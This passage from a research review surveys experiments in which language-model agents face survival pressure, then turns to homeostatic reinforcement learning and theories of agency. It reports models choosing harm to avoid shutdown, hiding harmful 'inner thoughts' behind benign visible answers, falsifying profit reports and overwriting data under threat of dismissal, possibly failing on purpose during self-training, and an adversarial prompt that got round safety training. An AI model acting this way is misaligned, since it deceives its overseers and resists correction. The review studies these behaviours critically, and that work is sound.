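The models may have treated the order to maintain their power as an order to collect as much as possible. In one printed log, an agent on turn 5 has 16 units, which is enough to finish, but calls this "dangerously low". Mohammadi and Yavari describe the prompt as neutral, but its stated goal is survival and it includes a "critical survival rule" against spending too long talking.

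The agents that left the grid alone often died, although dividing the battery fairly would have saved them all. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never harmed anyone, and fewer than half of them survived. They could coordinate by sending messages and transferring power, but no Claude agent made a transfer.

### A guilt signal made of text

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst offenders a simulated feeling of guilt. The harness keeps a variable, labelled cortisol after the stress hormone, with a maximum of 10:

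```
cortisolₜ₊₁ = max(0, cortisolₜ − 1) + 10 × (1 if the agent used the grid, otherwise 0)
```

While the value is high, the harness adds a passage containing "I feel a strong sense of guilt" to the prompt. A second variable, called endorphin, rises when an agent gives or receives power or spends time at the discussion table, and produces a sentence about satisfaction. These are the average uses of the grid per run when agents started with 10 units.

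| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No signals | 36.0 | 31.3 |
| Guilt and satisfaction | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Satisfaction only | 33.1 | 20.3 |
| Guilt only | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Both feelings described once, in the fixed prompt | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Both signals, plus a stored memory of each offence | 5.7 | 3.9 |

Guilt accounted for nearly all of the effect. Mohammadi and Yavari argue that a signal after the act is better than a moral instruction in the prompt, partly because agents given the instruction planned to use the grid first and make up for it later. The table supports this for Qwen, but for Gemini only when the signal is combined with memory. When agents started with 30 units, the moral instruction worked better than the signals alone for both models.

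For Gemini, the signals, which were a few sentences in the prompt, had a larger effect than hunger. They reduced uses of the grid by about 28 per run, while cutting the starting supply from 30 units to 10 added about 11.

### Starving with food in hand

Chen and colleagues adapted the Smallville design to a town cut off from supplies. A robot lives there with its human owner and another resident, and language models control all three. Each starts with 15 units of food and should eat three a day. An agent that eats less loses one hit point for every missing unit and dies when it has no hit points left. According to the prompt, it is possible to take other people's food "by robbing or stealing".

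In the main experiment, no robot stole anything. Over three runs, an automatic detector found no violations by GPT-4o and an average of 4.33 per run by DeepSeek-R1. Most were "spying", a label that covered watching a neighbour for a chance to get extra food.

The robots also died with much of their food uneaten. The GPT-4o robot died after two days on average, with 12 of its 15 units of food left. The DeepSeek-R1 robot lasted 3.33 days and left more than eight units. One printed plan, for a robot with 12 units of food and three hit points, schedules discussions of meal planning and "strategic resource management" but only one meal for the robot itself. A meal can supply one unit at most, so the robot would have lost two hit points under that plan. The harness may have caused some of the deaths, because it registers a meal only when the agent's text clearly says so, and Chen and colleagues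 report hallucinations in the resource system.

In a version of the simulation that fed starving agents automatically, the robots committed no recorded violations with the normal prompt. Violation totals ranged from 181 to 244 with an adversarial prompt designed to get around their safety training.

Extreme inequality also affected some models. Chen and colleagues gave the robot nothing, its owner 10 units and the other resident 100, then collected ten first-day plans from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 of stealing, while o4-mini's contained two and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. After the researchers added an ethical instruction, none of the three models' plans contained violations.

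### Cooperation at different levels of pressure

Pasichnyk varied the severity of hunger. His Survival Arena is a 9 by 9 grid with 16 agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every turn each agent uses up a fixed amount of food, its upkeep, and it dies when it has none left. Agents can gather, move, rest, train, trade and attack.

| Upkeep per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
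|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk compares the peak in trade at an upkeep of 5 to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, according to which performance is best at a medium level of stress. The peak is based on one run, and he acknowledges that he can't calculate confidence intervals. His two runs at an upkeep of 2 show only that the results were stable at that level.

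The totals also depend on how long the agents lived. At an upkeep of 7 they took 201 actions before the game ended, compared with 648 at an upkeep of 2. Completed trades rose from under 2% of actions at the lower upkeep to 4% at the higher, so by that measure agents cooperated more under the most severe pressure than under the mildest. Attacks fell from roughly 12% of actions to 9%.

Claude appeared peaceful in the two-agent test, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked dozens of times in most of these games, even when food was relatively easy to get. The studies don't contradict each other, because Masumori and Ikegami tested two other models in a different world. But evidently we can't assume that Claude models in general share and don't attack.

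In a further run, Pasichnyk kept upkeep low and had agents compete to reproduce, and there were no attacks. He attributes this to the new kind of competition, but he had also changed the grid size, the available actions and the length of the game.

### Threats of dismissal

Lu and colleagues studied the question in office work. Four models each acted as a company's financial manager, with access to five years of accounts. The system prompt said that repeated losses would get the model dismissed, and the researchers made sure the model knew that its work might go unchecked. The company made a profit for two years and then lost money for three.

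In the profitable years every report was accurate. In the final year Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 reported a false profit in four of five runs, and a Qwen3 model did so in two. Some also overwrote the original data. This is serious misconduct, but comparing good years with bad ones doesn't show that the threat of dismissal caused it, because a manager has no losses to hide when the company is profitable. A better test would compare these runs with runs that had the same losses but no threat of dismissal.

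They also built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 situations in which a model has to choose between accepting shutdown and harming others to avoid it. They asked 20 models to write a "superficial thought" that users would see and an "inner thought" that stayed hidden, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9% of its visible answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones.

The hidden answers may not be the model's real opinion. For three small models, Lu and colleagues also asked for one plain answer and then added a passage saying that the model's mission mattered most and shutdown would make it useless.

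| Model | Harmful choice as "inner thought" | As one plain answer | Plain answer, with the added passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

Asking a model for its secret thoughts seems to encourage malicious answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their format can have this effect, and that there is no agreed way to reveal a model's real thoughts.

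Two of their results count against the view that prompts explain everything. When they removed the list of choices, models still produced harmful plans at a similar rate, so the behaviour didn't depend on the list. They also found a pattern of activity inside the three small models that accompanies self-preserving answers. Strengthening it made harmful choices more common, and weakening it made them rarer. This shows the tendency has some internal basis. But the pattern might equally belong to a character the model is playing, and Lu and colleagues leave open whether models have a personality at all.

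In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and Moresca (2026) asked 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as the proposed successor. Because the facts are identical, any difference between the answers has to come from the assigned role. In most models, the role overrode the merits in more than 40% of cases. For example, models invented switching costs only when they were the ones being replaced. The bias grew when the prompt presented the two systems as competitors and shrank when it described the successor as a continuation of the same self. This is good evidence that models favour their assigned role, but the bias may not be specific to survival, since models also favoured their own product line.

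### Where the studies agree

Models behave very differently under identical rules. In DECIDE-SIM, the average number of times a model used the grid under scarcity ranged from 0.1 to 36 per run, and in the two-agent test some models killed while others gave their energy away. A general claim about what language models do when threatened is therefore likely to be wrong about several of them.

Small changes to the prompt, such as mentioning a game, guilt, ethics or a mission, also have large effects in nearly every study. Scarcity has less consistent effects. It led some DECIDE-SIM models to do more harm but made no clear difference to others, and attacks in the Survival Arena didn't become a larger share of actions as food ran short. If these models had a strong drive to keep their agents alive, scarcity would probably matter more and wording less.

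### Models from 2026

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. No one seems to have directly replicated the two-agent or poison tests on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's behaviour was peculiar to that model or has since spread or disappeared.

Newer simulations with survival rules are mostly used to study other questions. *You Only Align Once* (2026) studies how cooperation spreads in a Sugarscape where half the agents burn mainly sugar and the other half mainly spice, so they have to trade to avoid starving. *MicroVerse* (2026) measures how agents' accounts of themselves change over time, although its prompt explains how to survive and says that death is permanent.

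The nearest follow-up is Hansen and colleagues' Energy Society, which ran five small open models, several of them from 2026, over 30 simulated days. Agents use energy whenever they generate text, earn it by answering exam questions, and shut down at zero unless another agent donates some. Every version of the prompt made survival the main motivation and told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's.

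Agents rarely chose sabotage when the researchers gave them the option. In the competitive version, they sometimes used the subtler tactic of giving other agents self-serving advice. In the cooperative version, they donated energy to restart agents that had shut down, and some donors shut themselves down by doing so. One sentence about the group's total was enough to outweigh the instruction to survive. The donors' sacrifice was not necessarily permanent, because a later donation could restart them.

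## Running costs and internal drives: when continuing is the agent's own problem

Agent0's death is an event in a game, and someone could undo it by resetting its energy. Researchers also use words like "death" and "survival" for two quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What runs low | What happens at the limit | How the shortage can affect choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event in a game | A number in the simulation | The harness removes one character | The model reads the number in its prompt |
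| A running limit | The money, tokens or time that the agent's own calls use up | The program stops, whatever its task | The model reads the balance, if the harness reports it |
| An internal drive | A variable that the agent has to keep near a target | Possibly nothing | The distance from the target determines the reward, so training changes the agent |

### A budget that the agent's own calls use up

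Agents doing ordinary work commonly run under limits. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the harness stops when the agent has used up either its time or its budget for model calls, which includes the calls that power the agent itself. The prompt describes both limits simply as constraints on the task.

*BAGEN* (2026) distinguishes an internal budget, the tokens a model uses for its own reasoning, from an external budget, such as the cash and warehouse space an agent commits in its environment. When models had to predict their needs as a single figure, they were systematically too optimistic.

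A running limit can also end an agent's work without influencing its choices, if the agent has no information about how close the limit is. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a model that passed only 1 of 48 construction tasks under a cap of 115,000 output tokens. In 26 of the tasks it submitted the empty template because it had reached the cap before writing anything. When the harness began to report the remaining budget, the agent used the report to stop in time.

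### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a running cost in real money. Six agents used real online services, where they could write to people, publish, run code and receive payments. Two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on a local Gemma model. Nobody assigned them tasks. The harness woke each agent at intervals and charged every model call to a budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

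At first the harness woke the agents every five minutes. One agent woke dozens of times a night, at a few cents each time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The starting balance was $600 in real money. No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers replaced this limit with an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 an agent called sami made the first sale, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of its essays, which would cover eight hours of the allowance. Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on the agents, which were much worse at finding useful work than at doing assigned work, and partly on websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human. People had to create the agents' accounts and repair their failures. Because the agents relied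 on the allowance, the deployment doesn't show that an agent can earn enough to cover its running costs.

Some mistakes also had consequences outside a simulation. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. Masumori and colleagues saw no agent try to seize resources or escape containment. They don't present this as a guarantee of safety, since people monitored the agents and could halt any of them.

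### The memory graph

Each OpenLife agent stores short statements in a graph whose links have labels such as "caused" or "came before". A language model determines whether two statements are related, in what way and how strongly. The harness can therefore link a paper's submission to its later rejection even if the two records share few words. After about ten weeks, the main part of sami's graph had 2,690 nodes and 10,210 links. To answer a question, the harness searches the graph by following links with ordinary code instead of a model.

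The researchers used 12 questions to test four ways of searching sami's memory. A language model scored each answer's relevance from 0 to 3 without being told which method had produced it.

| Method | Relevance | Tokens read per question |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over single statements | 1.83 | 93 |
| Similarity search over whole files | 2.00 | 2,274 |
| The model reads an index of the whole memory | 2.36 | 20,226 |
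| Memory graph | 2.53 | 721 |

The graph's lead of 0.17 over the index could easily be chance, because there were only 12 questions and their individual scores varied by nearly a point. The difference in tokens read is much larger. The graph needed about one twenty-eighth as many as the index, which matters to an agent that pays for every call. The index gave the most complete answers.

### Why the agents became more active

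Masumori and colleagues counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes. At first, nearly all messages were replies. The spontaneous share then rose steeply and stayed high, even after the allowance reduced the total number of messages.

The need to earn a living may not explain the climb, because the researchers had rewritten the agents' instructions and the description of what they were in late April, shortly before it. They write that the new text plausibly drove much of the change, and that they can't cleanly separate its effect from behaviour that emerged by itself. The earlier setup had encouraged agents to stay silent unless someone addressed them, so removing that encouragement would produce more unprompted messages even in an agent with unlimited money. The agents could also find out that they were part of an artificial-life project,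 because the researchers didn't hide it.

Running agents with the old and the new wording on the same budget would measure the effect of the wording. Giving all the agents the new wording, but only some of them a budget, would measure the effect of having to pay. Masumori and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment, and they kept changing the system as it ran.

### Reward as a reduction in need

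An OpenLife agent reads its balance as text, and losing money doesn't alter the model's weights. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a shortage affects the agent more directly, because it determines the reward the agent learns from.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the idea as a theory of animal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the choice of reward to the designer. Keramati and Gutkin instead derive it from the state of the body. Let H be a list of internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature, and let hᵢ* be the ideal value, or set point, of each. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points:

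```
D(H)    = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)
rewardₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)
```

The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows with distance. The reward is positive when an action brings the body closer to its set points and negative when it takes the body further away.

This example uses the settings from a simulation by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man. The only variable is energy, with a set point of 0. Each step uses 0.003 units of energy, and a meal adds 0.1. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is the reduction in drive times 100.

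| Energy before | Action | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Eat | −0.403 | 0.2500 | 0.1624 | +8.76 |
| −0.5 | Wait | −0.503 | 0.2500 | 0.2530 | −0.30 |
| −0.1 | Eat | −0.003 | 0.0100 | 0.0000 | +1.00 |
| 0 | Eat | +0.097 | 0.0000 | 0.0094 | −0.94 |

The same meal gives the agent nearly nine times as much reward when it is very hungry as when it is slightly hungry, and a negative reward when it is full. A fixed reward of one point per meal would train the agent to keep eating even when full.

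Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent which maximises this reward keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. In discrete steps, for a run that never ends, the terms can be regrouped:

```
Σ γᵗ (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Dₜ₊₁
```

The left side is the total discounted reward. On the right, D₀ is the drive at the start, which the agent can't change, so it can only increase the total by reducing the later drives. If γ were 1, the rewards over a finite run would add up to the first drive minus the last. An agent could then nearly starve for a week without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate at the end.

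Because the agent adds up future rewards, it can learn to act before a need arises. In experiments that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a warning cue and then alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature shrank. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a temperature drive learned the same early response, since warming up in advance kept its temperature closer to the set point overall.

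Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, see an advantage for robots, which could learn to meet several needs without a reward defined outside their bodies. But a designer still has to choose the variables and set points, and a drive helps an agent survive only if those choices match the conditions for survival. In the example above, an episode ends if energy leaves the range from −1 to 1, so a set point of 0 keeps the agent safe. With a set point of 5, the same formula would reward the agent for eating until its energy rose above 1 and it died.

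### Linking one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked when an agent with such a drive would feed another, and they extended the work a year later. Their agents are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Unlike language models, they don't process words.

The simplest world is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to its partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

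Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy, and whether the partner's drive counted towards its own:

```
D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner
```

| Version | Observes partner's energy | Drives linked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Hardly ever shares |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Hardly ever shares |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
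| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Shares more selectively, when the partner is hungry |

The formula explains the pattern. In this world an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. With linked drives, feeding a hungry partner lowers the possessor's own drive by half the difference, about 1.47. Without the link, feeding the partner doesn't lower the possessor's drive at all, and passing up a meal puts the possessor at risk of going hungry, so information about the partner is useless to it.

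The unlinked agents failed to share even though the partner's collapse ended the episode for both. The reward penalized changes in drive but not the end of the episode. An agent can therefore fail to learn to keep itself running, even when a rule will stop it.

The pattern of successes and failures was the same in two larger worlds. In a short corridor, the possessor had to carry food to a trapped partner. In an open field, both agents could move, but an agent with very low energy became immobile until the other fed it, and random accidents could leave either agent in this state. A selfish agent might therefore have had a reason to keep its partner healthy, because it could need rescuing later. Agents without linked drives still didn't learn to help, though larger networks or longer training might give a different result.

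The linked agents had an unrealistic advantage because the simulation gave them their partner's exact energy level. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, replaced that level with an outward "expression", five numbers that the same fixed network computed from each agent's energy. The possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to its partner's expression.

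In the corridor, possessors with linked drives and a trained decoder kept both agents alive for an average of 2,147 to 2,812 steps, depending on the version. Possessors that could only read the partner's expression kept both alive for about 350. Those with linked drives but an untrained decoder reached 1,125 to 1,628 steps, a result Yoshida and Man had not expected and can't fully explain.

Linked agents unsurprisingly share, since the researchers put the partner's welfare into the reward. The more useful result is that knowing about another agent's need didn't lead agents to help. Kadambi and colleagues suggest extending these mechanisms to language models that handle images and sound, but they have not tested this.

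### The Embodied Mortal Agent

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, built an agent whose drive depends on what it says to others. The Embodied Mortal Agent has a simulated body that starts with 350 points of health and can only decline. In each encounter a partner makes a request, and the agent picks one of four actions:

| Action | Basic damage to the agent |
|---|---|
| Refuse silently | 0 |
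| Refuse and appeal for protection | 0.25 |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 |
| Answer and offer an exchange for protection | 1.75 |

If the agent answers, the partner then decides whether to protect it. A silent refusal gets no response, and so no protection. Without protection, the agent takes four more points of base damage from ageing. All damage grows as health falls, up to double near the end. At full health, the agent therefore loses about 4 points if it stays silent, 1.75 if it answers and is protected, and 5.75 if it answers and isn't. Answering is better than silence only if the partner protects the agent more than about 44% of the time.

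No language model chooses the action or writes the words. A fixed program turns the chosen action into a set text. The choice comes from a Bayesian controller, which keeps a running estimate of how often each action has led to protection, giving more weight to requests with similar phrasing and to experience with the same partner. It then calculates

```
value of an action = p(protected)   × remaining life if protected
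                   + p(unprotected) × remaining life if unprotected
```

"Remaining life" is the number of further encounters the agent could expect if it stayed silent and nobody protected it. The controller draws each probability at random from its current estimate and picks the action with the highest value, so it sometimes tries uncertain actions. The drive is homeostatic, with full health as the set point, though the agent can only slow its decline.

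The partners follow scripts. In one set of worlds, they mostly protect the agent if it answers a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. The other set reverses the rule. Each agent learned from 60 encounters with eight partners. Chen and Chen then tested 200 agents and repeated the tests on another 200.

### Changing the body, the history and the reset

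The body-swap test is the controlled comparison that the robot studies lacked. Chen and Chen varied an agent's health so that it had either 50 encounters left to live or one, and kept its history, partner and request the same. They measured the change in its choices as half the sum of the absolute differences in the four actions' probabilities, which is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for completely different behaviour. The change was 0.052 larger than in a version of the controller that had no access to its health (95% interval 0.050 to 0.054), and 0.051 larger in the second population.

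Health therefore affects only about one in twenty of the agent's choices. Switching the phrasing of a request from polite to businesslike had more than twice the effect. Health probably matters so little because the design multiplies the damage from answering and the damage from ageing by the same factor when health is low, so the balance between them hardly changes until the agent is close to death.

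To test the role of history, the researchers shuffled the phrasing among an agent's recorded encounters. The number of encounters, the actions and the outcomes stayed the same, but the phrasing was no longer linked to the outcomes. Before the shuffle, when the agents answered, they chose the right kind of answer about 20 percentage points more often than the wrong kind. Shuffling removed that lead, reducing it by 22.9 points in the first population and 23.6 in the second.

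What the agents had learned also helped them survive about 1.4 to 1.6 encounters longer than versions that ignored the phrasing and the partner, a gain of more than 5%. With a partner who broke the usual pattern, remembering that partner's own behaviour helped the agents survive over three encounters longer.

The reset test compared three conditions. In the first, damage lasted. In the second, the agent took damage during each encounter but then returned to its earlier health. In the third, its health never changed. When Chen and Chen made the agent give the right kind of answer instead of the wrong one, the probability of protection rose by about 0.30 in every condition. In the first two, this immediately added about 0.30 encounters of remaining life. That gain carried over to the next turn when damage lasted, but after a reset it was exactly zero, with an interval from zero to zero.

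That zero follows from the reset. If the program restores health to the same level after either answer, the agent must start the next turn with the same remaining life. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it isn't evidence about how mortality affects an agent.

Agents in the reset condition, like those whose health never changed, also had a different objective: they pursued an external score instead of remaining life. The score was four points for protection minus the damage from acting. It didn't include health, so we would expect their choices to depend less on health, as they did. To isolate the effect of lasting damage, an experiment would have to keep the agent's objective the same and change only the reset.

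The experiments show that this agent's parts can be separated and measured, which is much harder with a language model. They can't establish that the same connections would form in a system whose designers hadn't written them in. Chen and Chen acknowledge that they tested one configuration in one scripted world, and their conclusion that the agent has "synthetic linguistic agency" depends on their own definition of the term.

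### Keeping only the behaviour that gains resources

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) made changes to a language model's weights depend on whether the model gained a resource. They had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write and run code in a simulated network of Linux computers. The resource was storage space, which could hold backups of the model or its data. If a run produced a net gain in space, the harness kept the whole run as training material; otherwise, it discarded the run. After collecting 4,500 examples, the researchers trained a new version, which then repeated the process.

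Three lines started from identical models, and each continued to its thirteenth version. From the sixth version on, the lines differed in which earlier data they used. The figures are gigabytes gained per run, averaged over three separate tests.

| Training data for each new version | Version 1 | Best version | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All earlier rounds | 5.2 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| The three latest rounds | 5.7 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
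| The three best rounds | 7.3 | 19.1 | 9.5 |

All three lines started from identical models and improved by much more than the initial differences in their results, so selecting by results worked. The line that used the best rounds then collapsed at version 12. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that picking peak performances combined strategies that didn't fit together. They treat the poor results of versions 12 and 13 as continuing decline. But they trained both versions from the original model on the same three rounds of data, so version 13 was closer to a repeat of version 12 than to a further decline. With only one line per method, it is also hard to tell whether the method or chance caused the collapse.

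The models began to write code that failed on the first attempt. In the line of models trained on all earlier data, first-attempt success rose from 11% to 55% by version 3 but was 0% from version 6 on, although most of the code eventually ran. Dodgson and colleagues think the models had learned to fail on purpose, because each error gave them another chance to explore. A simpler explanation may be that training made early failures more common whether or not they helped the model. The harness gave every step of a successful run the same credit, including failed attempts, and a run with repairs produced more training examples than one without.

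The researchers say that their system has no reward apart from survival and no stand-in measure for a model to exploit, but the number of gigabytes gained is a stand-in, because a model's continuation didn't depend on it. When version 12 of the third line gained about half as much space as version 11, the researchers still trained version 13. The system prompt also told the model that its goal was to find and free up space for future backups, so it didn't have to discover that space mattered.

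## Agency: what would make these systems agents in their own right

Every system described so far is an agent in the usual engineering sense, including the model that Dodgson and colleagues trained to free up disk space. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Agent0 qualifies because the harness gives it a list of nearby food and carries out its moves. So does a thermostat, because it measures the temperature and switches the heating on.

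*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews many such definitions and objects that most rely on words like "action" and "goal", which are as hard to define as "agent". The textbook definition therefore doesn't settle whether Agent0 acts or whether a program merely executes text that a model produced. It also doesn't settle whether the goal of staying alive belongs to Agent0 or to the people who wrote the rules. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed stronger notions of agency that give conflicting answers to these questions.

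### Prediction, adaptation and learning

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that we can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and does what makes sense in light of them. He calls the last method the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are real. People take this stance towards a chess program because assuming that it wants to protect its queen is a far easier way to predict its next move than reading its code.

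The method works better for some of these agents than for others. If you assume that Isabella wants her Valentine's Day party to go well, you correctly predict that she invites people and decorates the café. If you assume that Agent0 wants energy, you predict that it walks to the food two cells away, but it stayed where it was. GPT-4o's attacks also seemed to depend on whether the prompt mentioned a game, which you wouldn't predict from a fixed desire to survive. Agency in Dennett's sense comes in degrees, and two agents that run on the same model can have different amounts of it. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks a related question about human action, whether agency is a property of certain systems or only a term that observers apply to them.

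In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the notation of the basic loop, a researcher changes the transition rule T and checks whether the policy π also changes. Their formal definition uses causal graphs that include the rules as variables, so a researcher can intervene on a rule and trace the effects.

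Suppose that stepping onto food in Agent0's grid took away 50 units of energy instead of supplying them. A Sugarscape agent would keep walking to food until it died. A language model would probably avoid the food if the prompt described the change. Otherwise, the agent would have to notice that its energy was falling, and it might fail to do so with only three short notes for memory. So whether it passes this test depends on the harness as well as the model.

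Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons. Yoshida and Man's small food-sharing networks are trained by reinforcement learning, so his argument for minimal agency applies to them. It applies to language models only if their developers have also used reinforcement learning to train them.

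In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung proposes describing a system's agency by a profile of its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons, instead of by a single threshold. An OpenLife agent that can publish essays and receive money would rate higher on impact than Agent0, which can change only a grid. Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, also treats agency as a matter of degree, but holds that it requires a sense of embodiment. She argues that a system can be an agent within a simple game, but that its agency is then as limited as the game.

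### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues set a harder test. They start from the idea, common to existing definitions, that an agent is a system that does something by itself in an environment, according to its own goals or norms. From this they derive three conditions, all of which a system must meet. Their examples show how a system can fail each one.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction follow its own norm? |
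|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell absorbing sugar by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is an agent in these examples. (The person with the tremor is an agent in general, but the tremor isn't one of their actions.)

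The first condition, individuality, requires a system to set its own boundary. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, we would have to ask what made the observer an individual, and the explanation would never end. A cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

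The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird acts even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, because a person diving into the sea and a person falling off the cliff move almost identically on the way down. What distinguishes the diver is that their muscles brought the fall about. The researchers express this with three equations:

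```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)      how the agent's state changes
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)      how the environment's state changes
Δp    = H_T(S)         how the agent alters the terms of their interaction
```

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's. Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other, and p is the part of Q that the agent can alter during some interval T. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, but the third is asymmetric because it depends on S alone. The diver's muscles change p at push-off, and gravity produces the rest of the motion.

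The third condition is normativity, which requires that things can go well or badly by the system's own standard. If a bacterium fails to find food, the reactions that maintain it run down. This precariousness makes some things good or bad for the bacterium, whether or not anyone is judging. A planet doesn't meet the condition, because it can't fail to obey gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone else has fixed.

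They combine the conditions by defining an agent as an autonomous organisation that can adaptively regulate its dealings with the environment, following norms set by what it needs to continue. An organisation is autonomous in this sense if it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation.

The definition doesn't mention being alive, as Tomczyk also points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. Barandiaran and colleagues expect that a network of habits could qualify as an agent if the habits sustained one another, so the definition doesn't exclude machines in advance.

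### The argument from stored beliefs and plans

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents like those in Smallville already have beliefs and desires. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and guides inference and action accordingly. A desire is an internal state that represents an outcome and moves the system to bring it about.
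2. A language agent stores sentences that represent its world, its goals and its plans.
3. The harness retrieves these sentences, and the model uses them to choose actions that would achieve the goals if the other sentences were true.
4. The stored sentences therefore do the work of beliefs and desires.
5. A system that acts on its beliefs and desires is an agent.

The first premise is a standard view in philosophy of mind. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reject both this view and the conclusion, but they say that anyone who holds the view will find it difficult to deny that systems like ChatGPT are agents. They give the example of a person who takes an umbrella after reading a forecast. The person hasn't seen any rain, so a language model's lack of eyes doesn't seem to matter to the inference.

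The third premise is about how the agents behave, and some of the evidence for it is strong. Gemini searched for the Tea in Pokémon because the item was on its list of goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its vending machine's daily fee as theft because its history contained a statement that the business had closed. In both cases, a stored sentence guided behaviour for a long time, even when the results were bad.

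Other cases fit the premise less well. Tom Moreno wasn't sure there was a party but remembered what he planned to discuss at it. A person who plans to discuss something at a party normally believes the party will happen. People hold inconsistent beliefs too, so one lapse doesn't refute the premise. But the more often this happens, the less the records resemble beliefs. Agent0's notes about maximising energy also had little visible connection to its decision to stand still.

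### Is the model playing a part?

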